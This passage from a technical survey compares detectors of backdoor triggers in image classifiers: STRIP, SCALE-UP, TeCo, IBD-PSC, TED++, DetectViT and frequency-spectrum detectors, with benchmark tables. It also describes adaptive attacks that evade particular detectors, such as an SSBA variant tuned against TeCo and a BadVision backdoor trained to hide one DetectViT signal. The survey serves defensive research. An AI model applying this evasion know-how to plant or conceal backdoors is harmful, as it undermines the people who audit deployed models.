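STRIP also detects large triggers. In one test, the trigger was a picture of the cartoon character Hello Kitty, laid over the whole image at 70% transparency. STRIP separated all the triggered images from all the clean ones, though narrowly, with a highest triggered score of 0.0024 bits and a lowest clean score of 0.0035. Two earlier detectors, Neural Cleanse and SentiNet, work less well as triggers get larger. SentiNet looks for a compact region that decides the prediction, whereas STRIP does not look for a region.

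The number of triggers had little effect on detection. When ten triggers each had their own target class, the worst false acceptance rate was 0.1%, at a false rejection rate of 0.5%. When all ten had the same target, the scores of triggered and clean inputs did not overlap. STRIP examines one input at a time, so the number of other triggers the model would respond to does not affect the result.

### The cost of each check

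STRIP runs the model N extra times for every input. On the traffic-sign network, Gao and colleagues measured 4.6 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction and another 6.1 milliseconds for STRIP with N = 10, nearly all of it spent running the model on the blends. The ten extra predictions took much less than ten times as long as one because a graphics processor can handle several images at once.

That measurement used ten blends, while the detection results in the table used 100. Ten may be enough, since all the triggered inputs in the GTSRB test scored below all the clean ones at around N = 10.

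An owner can choose N without having any triggered inputs. Clean scores vary partly because some images dominate a blend more than others, and partly because each score depends on which N images the firewall drew. Raising N reduces only the second kind of variation, so Gao and colleagues suggest increasing N until the standard deviation of the clean scores stops falling noticeably.

Even a small N can make STRIP too slow for some uses. *When the World Lies* (2026) applied a version of STRIP to controllers that plan their actions with a learned model of their surroundings. The method needed eight blends at every step, which made it impractical for real-time control.

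### What STRIP assumes about the trigger

STRIP works if the model remains confident when the triggered input is blended with nearly any clean image the firewall might draw. This requires an input-agnostic trigger, because each blend contains parts of an image that the attacker did not choose. Gao and colleagues present this as turning the attacker's strength into a weakness. A sticker that works on any sign is more useful to the attacker than one that works only on stop signs, but it also keeps the prediction constant when the firewall blends in other signs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP appears ineffective against triggers that work only on certain classes.

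For STRIP to detect a trigger, the trigger must work on inputs of any class and still determine the prediction after blending. If the two images have equal weights of one half, a trigger with an amplitude of 16 changes the blend by only 8, and the second image adds its own shapes and edges. A trigger that is much stronger than necessary will still determine the prediction. One that is barely strong enough to override a stop sign may not, and the predictions then become as random as they would be for a clean blend. This can happen even when the attack success rate is high, because researchers measure that rate on unblended inputs.

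STRIP is poorly suited to some triggers that send inputs of every class to the target class. An attacker can generate a different pattern for each image instead of using one pattern for all of them. Blending a triggered stop sign with a warning sign then produces an image for which the pattern was not designed. Hou and colleagues attribute the failures of STRIP and similar detectors in their tests to the assumptions that the trigger does not depend on the image and that it survives processing of the image.

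STRIP's performance also depends on how confident the model is in general. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) tested STRIP on models trained to be accurate on rare groups of examples as well as common ones, and found no entropy threshold that caught the triggered inputs without also catching clean ones. The paper attributes this to the strong regularization such training needs, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. The resulting models were not very confident about anything, so entropy was high for both clean and triggered inputs.

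An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train a model to hide the entropy gap. Gao and colleagues reply that the clean scores of such a model look abnormal. In their CIFAR-10 test, these scores no longer followed a normal distribution and were always above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, while those of the ordinary backdoored model with the same trigger averaged 1.11. This is a useful warning sign, but the owner has to know what scores are normal for her model, and she usually has no clean version for comparison. High entropy can also have a harmless cause, as in the strongly regularized models.

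### What later evaluations found

Researchers have since tested STRIP against many more attacks, with much less favourable results. Liu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using five datasets and two network architectures for each. They tested seven attacks, all of which poisoned 10% of the training data and trained the model to assign triggered images to the target class whatever their true class. The attacks' success rates ranged from 76% to 100%. The table summarises STRIP's AUROC over the ten combinations of dataset and architecture, or eight for the low-frequency attack, which required too much computation on the largest images.

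| Attack | Trigger | Average AUROC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency | Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0.965 | 0.912 | 0.995 |
| BadNets | Small patch | 0.855 | 0.736 | 0.992 |
| Blended | Second picture laid faintly over the image | 0.831 | 0.533 | 0.959 |
| SSBA | Faint pattern, different for each image | 0.643 | 0.364 | 0.808 |
| LIRA | Faint pattern, different for each image | 0.639 | 0.465 | 0.993 |
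| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 0.525 | 0.356 | 0.726 |
| Input-aware | Visible pattern, different for each image | 0.416 | 0.249 | 0.944 |

STRIP had its three highest averages against the three attacks that add the same pattern to every image. It did much worse against the other four, whose triggers change the pixels differently from one image to the next. Visibility does not explain the difference, since the input-aware trigger is visible and had the lowest average. These results suggest that STRIP needs a pattern that keeps its effect when the rest of the image changes. They also show that STRIP can miss dirty-label attacks, so when it misses a clean-label attack, the correct labels may not be the reason.

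Most of the input-aware results have an AUROC below 0.5, which means that triggered inputs usually had higher entropy than clean ones. Reversing the test would not help the owner, because she does not know which attack she faces, and a reversed test would miss an ordinary patch.

The network's architecture made a large difference in some cases. On the dataset with the largest images, STRIP's AUROC against the input-aware attack was 0.421 for a convolutional network and 0.944 for a transformer. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments with different random seeds and concluded that STRIP's performance depends partly on the network's architecture.

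Different papers also report very different numbers for nominally the same attack. Hou and colleagues (2024) and Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, both tested STRIP on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network. The figures from Liu and colleagues are for a close variant of that network.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Liu and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.790 | 0.931 | 0.641 |
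| Blended | 0.726 | 0.453 | 0.739 |
| Input-aware | 0.283 | 0.962 | 0.987 |
| WaNet | 0.395 | 0.469 | 0.456 |

STRIP's results are consistent across all three papers only for WaNet, where its AUROC is always below 0.5. For the input-aware attack, the results range from worse than chance to nearly perfect. The small BadNets patch should be the easiest case, but STRIP's AUROC against it ranges from 0.641 to 0.931 on the same architecture, and *NCCR* (2025) reports a detection score of 0.988 on a deeper network. A failed attack cannot explain the low figure from Le and colleagues, because their patch succeeded on every triggered input. The blended results are also hard to reconcile with the complete separation that Gao and colleagues found for the Hello Kitty trigger on the same dataset.

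The papers differ in their triggers, training settings and STRIP code, and none isolates the cause. All four later papers also propose a rival detector, so their authors had little reason to look for settings that suited STRIP. Comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons between papers, because the training and the detector's settings are more likely to match. In *NCCR*, for example, the score on CIFAR-10 was 0.988 for BadNets, 0.742 for a blended trigger, and lower still for the clean-label attacks SIG and Refool. Le and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.69 over nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on GTSRB.

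Most of these figures are AUROCs, but *IDEA* (2026) reports detection rates for AI agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. With its threshold set to reject 1% of 1,000 clean steps, STRIP detected 93.7% of the steps that contained a patch trigger, but at most 16.9% for each other kind of trigger. These rates count all triggered steps, including any in which the agent did not follow the trigger, so some of the missed steps may have been harmless.

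Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) extended STRIP to text and audio, and *STEP* (2026) found that it detected some added sounds almost perfectly. STRIP has done worse in semantic segmentation, where a model classifies each pixel instead of the whole image. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) calculated an entropy for each pixel, combined these into one score, tested it on 250 clean and 250 triggered images, and concluded that entropy-based detection is ineffective for such models. One possible reason is that an attack may change the classes in only part of the image, so the unaffected pixels dilute the score.

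The controllers in *When the World Lies* offer the most direct evidence that blending itself can hide a trigger. When the firewall blended the input images and compared the resulting actions, it detected a patch perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but reached only 0.72 for a trigger added to the image as a pattern, because blending weakened the pattern's effect on the chosen action. Blending the model's internal representations of the images instead raised the AUROC for that trigger to 1.00 and took a fraction of the time. However, this method requires access to the model's inner layers, which customers of an online service do not have.

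## Other tests of whether a prediction is too stable

STRIP tests a prediction by blending a second image into the input, which can also weaken the trigger. Other detectors also look for predictions that a trigger has made unusually hard to change, but they test for this differently. SentiNet pastes part of the image onto other images, SCALE-UP brightens the image, TeCo damages it in 15 different ways, and IBD-PSC changes the model's parameters. These choices affect which triggers a detector can catch and how much access to the model it needs.

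### Moving part of the image

If a yellow sticker makes a model classify a stop sign as "speed limit", the same sticker should work on a warning sign. SentiNet, which appeared at about the same time as STRIP, cuts out the part of the image that most influenced the prediction and tries it on other images. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, describe the following steps:

1. Make a heat map of the areas behind the prediction with Grad-CAM, a technique that uses the model's gradients (how much its output changes when its internal features change). Keep every area above 15% of the map's maximum.
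2. Make further versions of this region that leave out areas supporting other likely classes, so that at least one version covers the sticker without the sign.
3. Paste the region onto 100 clean images and count how many the model now assigns to the input's predicted class.
4. Fill the region with random noise, paste it onto the same images and record the model's average confidence.
5. Reject the input if these two numbers fall outside a boundary fitted to clean images.

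The noise test is necessary because a large region can change a prediction just by covering the object underneath. If the model stays confident when noise covers the same area, the region's content must have caused the change.

On a face-recognition network with a square trigger, SentiNet caught 365 of the 368 triggered images that fooled the model and rejected 0.3% of clean ones. It did worse on a road-sign network from Gu and colleagues that used a yellow flower as the trigger, catching 85% of the successful triggered images and rejecting 13% of clean ones. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the network's coarse heat maps, which probably included areas unrelated to the trigger. These detection rates exclude triggered images that failed to fool the model, so they are not directly comparable with STRIP's.

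SentiNet needs the model's gradients and a trigger compact enough to cut out. It took about 2.5 seconds per image on the hardware of the time.

### Brightening or damaging the image

SCALE-UP needs only the predicted labels. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps the results at maximum brightness, and runs the model on the five copies. Its score is called scaled prediction consistency:

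SPC(x) = number of copies with the same label as x / total number of copies.

The owner rejects inputs whose score is above a threshold. She doesn't need clean images to calculate the score, but if she has some from each class, she can correct for classes whose labels are naturally stable.

*SCALE-UP* relies on the observation that brightening a trigger's pixels doesn't stop the trigger from working and can even help it. The defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so she brightens the whole image. In the paper's experiments, a backdoored model's confidence in the label it first predicted fell quickly for clean images and stayed fairly steady for triggered ones. In a model without a backdoor, confidence fell for both.

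The paper also proves that a simplified model of a neural network assigns every brightened triggered image to the target class as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones. Most attackers poison far less of the data than that, and the theorem doesn't explain why clean images change class, so the main support for the method is experimental.

Without clean images, SCALE-UP's AUROC ranged from 0.918 to 0.971 across four dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10. It was lowest for WaNet, the warping attack, for which STRIP scored 0.475 in the same test. SCALE-UP added about 5% to the time of an ordinary prediction when the model processed the copies together.

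One weakness is the limit on pixel values. Hou and colleagues point out that a white square cannot get any brighter, so it disappears once the area around it has also turned white. A clean image whose pixels are mostly black or white hardly changes, so it keeps its label and looks suspicious. The score is also coarse, because with five copies it can take only six values. If many clean images keep their label in all five, no threshold can separate them from triggered ones.

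TeCo, by Liu and colleagues, also uses only labels, but it compares them across 15 common image corruptions, such as noise and blur, at five severity levels each. For each corruption, it records the lowest severity that changes the label, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers, and a high score is suspicious.

Suppose there were only five corruptions. A clean stop sign might change label at severities 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2, which have a standard deviation of 0.63. A stop sign with a sticker might keep its label at every severity under three corruptions and lose it at severity 1 under the other two. If 6 means the label never changed, the values are 6, 6, 1, 6 and 1, which have a standard deviation of 2.45.

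Liu and colleagues found that backdoored models lost accuracy on clean images at similar rates under most corruptions, while the attack success rate varied much more from one corruption to another. They suggest that the model learns the trigger as a shortcut, and that some corruptions destroy the trigger. TeCo averaged an AUROC of 0.94 over the same attacks, datasets and architectures on which STRIP averaged 0.69. Its lowest AUROC was 0.682, for a small patch on CIFAR-10 with a transformer.

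TeCo needs no clean images to compute its score, but choosing a threshold without them is difficult. A fixed threshold of 1 classified about 79% of inputs correctly on average. TeCo is also slow because it can require 75 extra predictions per input. On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues measured 0.56 seconds per image for TeCo, compared with 0.065 for STRIP and 0.021 for SCALE-UP.

### Changing the model

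Hou and colleagues designed IBD-PSC to scale up the parameters of a model's batch-normalisation layers and leave the image unchanged, because pixel values have a maximum and parameters do not. Batch normalisation adjusts each feature to a standard average and spread, then multiplies it by one learned number, γ, and adds another, β.

The owner first prepares a set of altered models:

1. Multiply γ and β by 1.5 in the last batch-normalisation layer, then in the last two, and so on, until the altered model misclassifies more than 60% of her 100 clean images. Call the number of scaled layers k.
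2. Make five altered models by scaling the last k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 layers.

When an input x arrives, the original model predicts a label, y′. IBD-PSC then averages the probabilities that the altered models give to this label:

PSC(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(y′ | x), for i = k, …, k + n − 1.

Here n is the number of altered models, and pᵢ(y′ | x) is the probability that the model with i scaled layers assigns to y′ for input x. PSC stands for parameter-oriented scaling consistency. Hou and colleagues used n = 5 in their tests and rejected inputs with scores above 0.9.

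Suppose the original traffic-sign model correctly classifies a clean stop sign as "stop". As the owner scales more layers, the probability of "stop" might fall from 0.62 to 0.04:

(0.62 + 0.41 + 0.20 + 0.08 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.27.

For a stop sign with the yellow sticker, the original label is "speed limit", and its probability might barely change:

(0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 + 0.95 + 0.91) / 5 = 0.96.

The firewall accepts the clean sign and rejects the one with the sticker.

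Hou and colleagues explain the difference theoretically. Assuming features follow a mixture of normal distributions, they prove that scaling can make the features as large as the defender likes, and that a backdoored model with large enough features predicts the target class for any input. The prediction for a clean stop sign therefore changes from "stop" to "speed limit", while the prediction for the sign with the sticker is already "speed limit" and stays the same. In practice, scaling one layer enough to cause this was unreliable, so IBD-PSC scales several layers by a small factor.

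IBD-PSC needs access to the model's parameters and works only on networks with batch-normalisation layers. Preparing the altered models takes some time and storage, but checking an input took only 0.017 seconds once they were all in memory.

### How the tests compare

Hou and colleagues tested all these detectors except SentiNet against seven dirty-label attacks, using the same type of network throughout. The table shows each detector's mean AUROC across the seven attacks on each dataset. The last dataset contains 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

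| Detector | Access to the model | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Probabilities | 0.645 | 0.655 | 0.667 |
| SCALE-UP | Labels | 0.874 | 0.726 | 0.747 |
| TeCo | Labels | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.904 |
| IBD-PSC | Parameters | 0.991 | 0.965 | 0.990 |

These means are calculated from the paper's individual results. The paper's summary column gives some different figures, including a lower 0.731 for SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10.

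IBD-PSC did best by a wide margin, though its own designers ran the test. SCALE-UP's results varied most. On GTSRB, its AUROC was 0.913 for a small patch and 0.309 for WaNet. The SCALE-UP paper reports 0.918 for WaNet on CIFAR-10.

A detector can also have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms, especially on clean images from the target class. On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP had an AUROC of 0.962 against the small patch, but it rejected 73% of clean images from the target class and 29% of other clean images. For each of eight attacks, it rejected at least 54% of clean images from the target class.

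IBD-PSC was much better in most cases, and in the small-patch test it rejected only 0.2% of clean target-class images. But against WaNet it rejected 69% of clean target-class images and 8% of the others, despite an AUROC of 0.984. If speed-limit signs were the target class, a traffic-sign firewall with these error rates would discard most genuine ones.

The theory behind IBD-PSC gives reason to expect such errors. If scaling pushes every input towards the target class, an image already in that class should keep its label, with or without a trigger. However, Hou and colleagues were surprised to find that the altered models often assigned clean target-class images to other classes. This helps the detector, but the theorem does not predict it, so owners cannot assume it will happen with their own models.

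SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC also work less well when some classes have many more training examples than others. *RPP* (2026) found that with balanced training data, IBD-PSC detected 99.4% of images with the BadNets trigger and rejected 4.5% of clean ones. With an imbalance factor of 200, it detected 51.7% and rejected 17.8% of clean images. SCALE-UP's detection rate fell from 100% to 67.3%, and its false rejection rate rose from 19.3% to 54.1%. Real road photographs probably include many more speed-limit signs than rare warning signs, so balanced benchmarks may overstate how well these detectors would work in use.

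An attacker who controls training can also optimise the model to defeat a particular test. In *SCALE-UP*, such an attack reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.467, but small amounts of random noise then stopped the trigger working. Liu and colleagues found that attacks adapted to evade TeCo often lowered the model's accuracy or the attack's success rate. One exception was SSBA, which gives each image its own faint pattern. On CIFAR-10, the adapted SSBA attack lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.868 to 0.591 while keeping a success rate of 92% and a clean accuracy of 90%. It failed on two other datasets, where TeCo's AUROC stayed at about 0.91.

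### Comparing features with those of clean images

The model recognises a genuine speed-limit sign by its shapes and colours, but gives a triggered stop sign the same label because of the sticker. An owner who can see the model's internal features can look for this difference without altering the input. The distance score that Xian and colleagues recommend does this, but the best layer to examine varies between networks.

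Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2024), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, choose the layer from the behaviour of clean images. Their method has four steps:

1. For each class, average the features of the available clean images at every layer in the second half of the network.
2. Measure how closely each clean image matches its class average at each layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction.
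3. Find the layer where this similarity rises most. Add up each image's similarities at that layer and the two before it, and calculate the mean and standard deviation of these sums.
4. For a new input, calculate the same sum using the average for its predicted class. Reject the input if the sum is too many standard deviations below the mean.

The method works because clean images start to resemble their class earlier in the network than triggered images do. By the last layers the two can look alike, so a detector that examines only those layers may miss the difference. Jebreel and colleagues found that a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations gave a good balance between missed triggers and false alarms.

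Against five dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10, the method detected between 91% and 100% of triggered inputs and rejected less than 2% of clean ones. On GTSRB, it detected at least 99.99% of triggered inputs and rejected between 4.7% and 6.7% of clean ones. In the same tests, STRIP detected 69% of inputs with a small patch on CIFAR-10 and 32% on GTSRB.

This method works as long as the trigger makes the input's features different from those of clean images in the same predicted class. The trigger does not need to survive blending, brightening or any other change. However, the owner needs access to the model's internal layers, as well as clean images from every class she wants to check.

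### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

TED++, published in October 2025, sorts the owner's clean images at every layer of the network by how close their features are to the input's, and records the position of the first image from the predicted class. For a genuine speed-limit sign, another speed-limit sign should be near the top of the list at every layer. A triggered stop sign tends to be closer to other classes in the early layers and move towards speed-limit signs in later ones.

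An earlier version, TED, used only these positions, so it could miss an input whose closest clean image was in the target class, even though the input was far from every clean image. TED++ estimates how spread out the clean images are and gives the worst possible position to any input outside the normal range. It then learns the usual pattern of positions from clean images and rejects inputs that fit the pattern poorly.

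With only five clean images per class, TED++ had an average AUROC of 0.967 over nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.958 on GTSRB. Le and colleagues measured 0.888 and 0.837 for IBD-PSC in the same tests. IBD-PSC did better against several common attacks, including WaNet on CIFAR-10, but failed against some triggers that work only on certain source classes. For one such attack on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.485, compared with 0.998 for TED++. These triggers need features of the source class to work, which may be why the prediction is less stable when IBD-PSC scales the model's parameters.

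Two detectors from 2026 are designed for models built on vision encoders. A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other models to use. It has no class labels, so SCALE-UP and TeCo cannot test it directly. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the image into 256 patches and hides them one by one in random order. It computes an embedding after each step, stops when three quarters are hidden, and groups similar embeddings together. If the embeddings form more than one group, it rejects the image.

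The embedding of a clean image changes gradually as more of it is hidden. If the image contains a trigger, the embedding barely changes at first because the encoder ignores most of the picture. It then jumps when enough of the trigger is hidden that the trigger stops working. BackdoorIDS needs no clean images, but it has to run the encoder nearly 200 times for each input.

*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the same group's next detector, needs no altered copies. It examines vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. A transformer has several attention heads, each of which weights some patches more than others. On a clean image, different heads usually concentrate on different areas. A visible patch trigger makes nearly all of them concentrate on the same area, so the first score measures how much their attention overlaps. A faint pattern over the whole image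 affects the heads unevenly, so the second score measures how much the narrowness of their focus varies. DetectViT rejects an input if either score is more than three standard deviations above the average for clean images.

The researchers compared the detectors on four attacks designed for vision transformers. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false rejection rate, both in per cent. BadVision targets a model that writes text about images, so the two detectors that need class labels can't be used on it.

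| Detector | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 78.0 / 61.9 | 55.0 / 51.8 | 99.2 / 39.5 | Not applicable |
| SCALE-UP | 88.7 / 30.7 | 85.0 / 42.0 | 91.8 / 65.0 | Not applicable |
| BackdoorIDS | 80.8 / 9.7 | 5.0 / 10.8 | 93.2 / 16.9 | 96.0 / 16.0 |
| DetectViT | 100 / 1.6 | 90.8 / 5.9 | 100 / 0.2 | 96.0 / 3.0 |

BackdoorIDS missed nearly all the TrojViT inputs because that attack puts the backdoor in the final classifier, where it does not affect the embeddings. DetectViT needed both of its scores because the overlap score by itself caught every BadViT and BadCLIP input but none from BadVision, which uses a faint pattern.

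DetectViT's clean images do not have to resemble the model's normal inputs, which is convenient but makes the false rejection rate less predictable. In theory, the three-standard-deviation rule rejects about 0.15% of clean images for each score, but it rejected 20% in the TrojViT test, where the clean set was 64 photographs of food.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that a successful attack can avoid one of DetectViT's two signals, although the paper describes both as unavoidable. When the attacker trained the BadVision backdoor to suppress the second signal, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 35%, but DetectViT detected none of the triggered inputs. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can submit several images.

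TED++ and DetectViT have the strongest results among these newer detectors, but their papers use different networks and attacks, so the figures do not show which is better. DetectViT took at most 0.023 seconds per image, including the model's normal work, while TeCo took between 1.8 and 4.3 seconds on the same hardware.

*Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) reverses the usual stability test. Its detector, NPDT, adds a layer that suppresses trigger-related features, then compares the model's labels with and without this layer. A clean image should keep its label and a triggered one should lose the target label, so a change indicates an attack. This takes little more time than an ordinary prediction, but the owner must be able to run an altered copy of the model.

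### The shared assumption

STRIP, SentiNet, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC all assume that a trigger keeps the prediction fixed under changes that would alter it for a clean input. A weak trigger can therefore get past them, and a clean image with very strong evidence for its class can cause a false alarm. The change also has to suit the trigger. For example, brightening can erase a white square that would survive blending.

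TeCo is a partial exception because it detects a trigger only if the trigger survives some corruptions much better than others. If the label survived all 15 corruptions at every severity, TeCo would record a six for each one and give the input a score of zero, the least suspicious score possible. An input whose label changed at the mildest level of every corruption would also score zero.

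## Frequency detectors: looking for traces of the trigger in the image

A weak trigger can pass a stability test because the model does not rely on it enough, but it still changes the pixels. Some detectors look for that change in the image's frequency content. Photographs contain little fast variation in brightness, while a digitally pasted pattern often contains a lot.

### Measuring slow and fast variation

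Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across an image. It is low in a sky that fades towards the horizon and high in a wire fence seen from a distance. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. Each wave has a coefficient that gives how much of that wave the image contains. The coefficients make up the image's frequency spectrum.

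For a row of N pixels with brightness g₀, g₁, …, the coefficient for frequency k is

Dₖ = Σₓ gₓ cos[π(x + ½)k / N], for k = 0, …, N − 1.

This version leaves out a scaling factor. At k = 0 the cosine is 1 everywhere, so D₀ is the total brightness. Higher values of k give waves that oscillate faster.

Suppose a faint trigger brightens and darkens four neighbouring pixels in turn: +1, −1, +1, −1. At k = 3, the fastest wave, the four cosines are 0.383, −0.924, 0.924 and −0.383. Their signs match the pattern's, so every product is positive:

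D₃ = 0.383 + 0.924 + 0.924 + 0.383 = 2.61.

The table compares this pattern with two others.

| Four pixels | D₀ | D₁ | D₂ | D₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating: 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 1.08 | 0 | 2.61 |
| Slow ramp: 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 | −3.15 | 0 | −0.22 |
| One bright pixel: 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | −0.38 | −0.71 | 0.92 |

The size of each number matters here, since a minus sign only means that the wave is upside down. Most of the alternating pattern's weight is in the highest-frequency coefficient, and nearly all of the ramp's weight is in the two lowest. The single bright pixel's weight is spread over all four.

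The transform is additive, so the coefficients of an image with a pattern added are the image's coefficients plus the pattern's. Adding the alternating pattern with an amplitude of 4 to a strip of sky with brightness 100, 110, 120 and 130 changes D₁ from −31.5 to −27.2, which is well within the normal variation between photographs. D₃ changes from −2.2 to 8.2, so its size almost quadruples. The change is therefore much easier to notice at high frequencies, where the sky's own coefficients are small.

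For a whole image, the transform multiplies each pixel by two cosines, one for each direction:

D(k, l) = Σₓ Σᵧ g(x, y) cos[π(x + ½)k / N₁] cos[π(y + ½)l / N₂].

A 32×32 image has 1,024 coefficients for each colour channel. Researchers usually plot them as a heat map with the slowest variation in the top left corner and the fastest in the bottom right. An inverse transform recovers the original image exactly, so the spectrum contains the same information as the pixels.

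### Why triggers leave high-frequency traces

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) compared the average spectra of clean and triggered images in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*. In photographs, the average spectrum falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, because colours mostly change gradually and sharp edges take up little of the picture. A wave with 16 times the frequency therefore contributes about 1/256 as much. Yang and colleagues used the same property to derive their checkerboard trigger.

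Every trigger in the comparison added visible high-frequency content, for different reasons:

- **Patches.** A small patch has the same effect as the single bright pixel in the table. Describing something confined to a few pixels takes waves of many frequencies, including fast ones. The edge of a pasted square is also an abrupt jump in brightness.
- **Watermarks and noise.** A watermark stamped over the whole image has little relation to the pixels around it, so neighbouring pixels become less alike. Many faint triggers produced by optimisation look like noise and consist mostly of fast variation.
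- **Generated features.** One attack uses a generative network to add a facial feature, such as a smile, as the trigger. Such networks enlarge a small internal representation into a full image, and the enlargement leaves high-frequency artefacts.
- **Blends.** Zeng and colleagues attribute the traces of blended triggers to the mixing of two unrelated images, which can make neighbouring pixels vary more.

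The explanation for blends is incomplete. Because the transform is additive, a weighted average of two unrelated photographs should on average have no more high-frequency energy than the sharper of the two. The blended trigger in these tests was the Hello Kitty cartoon, whose hard outlines may cause much of the effect. If so, blending in a soft-focus photograph would leave a weaker trace.

More recent evidence supports the explanation for patches. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) divided the cosine spectrum into bands and measured how much a patch of altered pixels changed each one. The seventh band, in the high-frequency region, changed the most. The method then adds random noise to high frequencies during training to imitate triggers.

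All these comparisons involve triggers edited into image files. A yellow sticker on a real stop sign is photographed through the same lens as the sign, so its edges are about as sharp as the sign's own. Results for pasted patches may therefore overstate how well a frequency detector would work on photographs of physical triggers.

### A detector trained on imitation triggers

The owner of the traffic-sign classifier has no triggered images to learn from, so Zeng and colleagues make imitations:

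1. Collect clean images and make an altered copy of each by one of five methods: adding a white rectangle of random size and position, adding a rectangle of random colour, adding random noise, drawing a shadow of random shape, or blending in a faint copy of another image.
2. Apply the cosine transform to the clean images and the altered copies.
3. Train a small classifier to tell the two groups of spectra apart.
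4. When an input arrives, transform it, run the classifier and reject the input if the classifier puts it in the altered group.

None of these steps uses the protected model or its training labels. The detector's only labels are "clean" and "altered", which the owner assigns. Its output is the same whether or not the model has a backdoor, and however well the model learned the trigger, so a trigger too weak to keep a prediction stable is no harder to detect for that reason. But the detector will also reject a harmless edited picture if the edit resembles one of the imitations.

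Zeng and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, on German traffic signs (GTSRB) and on PubFig, a set of photographs of famous faces. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, they used seven triggers, which were a white square, a watermark, a patterned square, a small natural picture, the Hello Kitty blend and two kinds of nearly invisible change. On PubFig, they left out the nearly invisible changes and added the generated facial feature. The detection rate averaged 98.5% across the 20 combinations of trigger and dataset. The white square was the hardest trigger to detect on all three datasets, with rates of 90.5%, 92.6% and 96.9%.

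The cosine transform greatly improved detection. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on pixels instead of spectra caught an average of only 26% of triggered images. The pixels contain the same information, but it is apparently much harder for a small network to extract.

Triggers were easier to detect in larger images. For 224×224-pixel images of faces, a linear classifier, which takes a fixed weighted sum of the coefficients, was enough. On 32×32 images it caught only 28% of white-square triggers, and Zeng and colleagues needed a network with six convolutional layers. They point out that a larger image has more high-frequency coefficients in which a trace can appear.

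None of the 20 test cases used a trigger from the detector's training data, but Zeng and colleagues still designed the detector with some knowledge of the attacks. They chose the five alterations because they follow the same general methods as known attacks, and a random white rectangle is very similar to a white square. They also chose the six-layer network by comparing how well different networks detected the test triggers. With five layers, the detector caught 77% of white squares and 83% of one kind of invisible trigger. With six, it caught 90.5% and 100%. The two networks had almost the same accuracy on their own training data, 98.58% and 98.64%, so an owner without triggered images would have had no obvious reason to prefer the better one. Choosing a network this way is close to the mistake of tuning on test data that Arp and colleagues warn about.

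### False rejections and unfamiliar images

The 98.5% figure does not include false alarms. Zeng and colleagues report overall accuracy instead of a false rejection rate, but the one can be worked out from the other. Half of each test set was clean, so accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images accepted. Rearranging gives

false rejection rate = 1 + detection rate − 2 × accuracy.

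For the white square on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.1% and the detection rate was 90.5%, so the false rejection rate was 1 + 0.905 − 1.882 = 0.023, or 2.3%. The other six triggers on CIFAR-10 give almost the same figure, as expected if the clean images were the same.

This detector also needs far more data than most firewalls. Its training set for CIFAR-10 had 50,000 clean images and 50,000 altered ones, while a typical owner has about 1,000 clean images. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained the detector on one public dataset and used it on another. They also tried tuning it on 100 clean images from the new dataset and 100 altered ones. The table shows average detection rates, with false rejection rates calculated by the formula. TSRD is a set of Chinese traffic signs.

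| Trained on | Used on | Tuned? | Average detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | No | 98.0% | 2.3% |
| GTSRB | GTSRB | No | 98.1% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | No | 99.2% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Yes | 91.2% | About 17% |
| GTSRB | TSRD | No | 93.4% | 70.9% |
| GTSRB | TSRD | Yes | 97.1% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | No | 95.7% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | Yes | 92.9% | 24.8% |

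The PubFig results imply a false rejection rate of about 1.4% for five of the six triggers and an unexplained 12% for the generated feature.

The detector trained on CIFAR-10 had its highest detection rate on German traffic signs, but it also rejected 63% of the clean ones. It had learned what clean photographs of animals and vehicles look like, and many signs looked different. Tuning lowered the false rejection rate to about 17% but cut the detection rate for blended triggers from 96% to 46%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between the two datasets. On Chinese signs, tuning did not reduce detection of blended triggers, but the detector still rejected at least a quarter of clean images.

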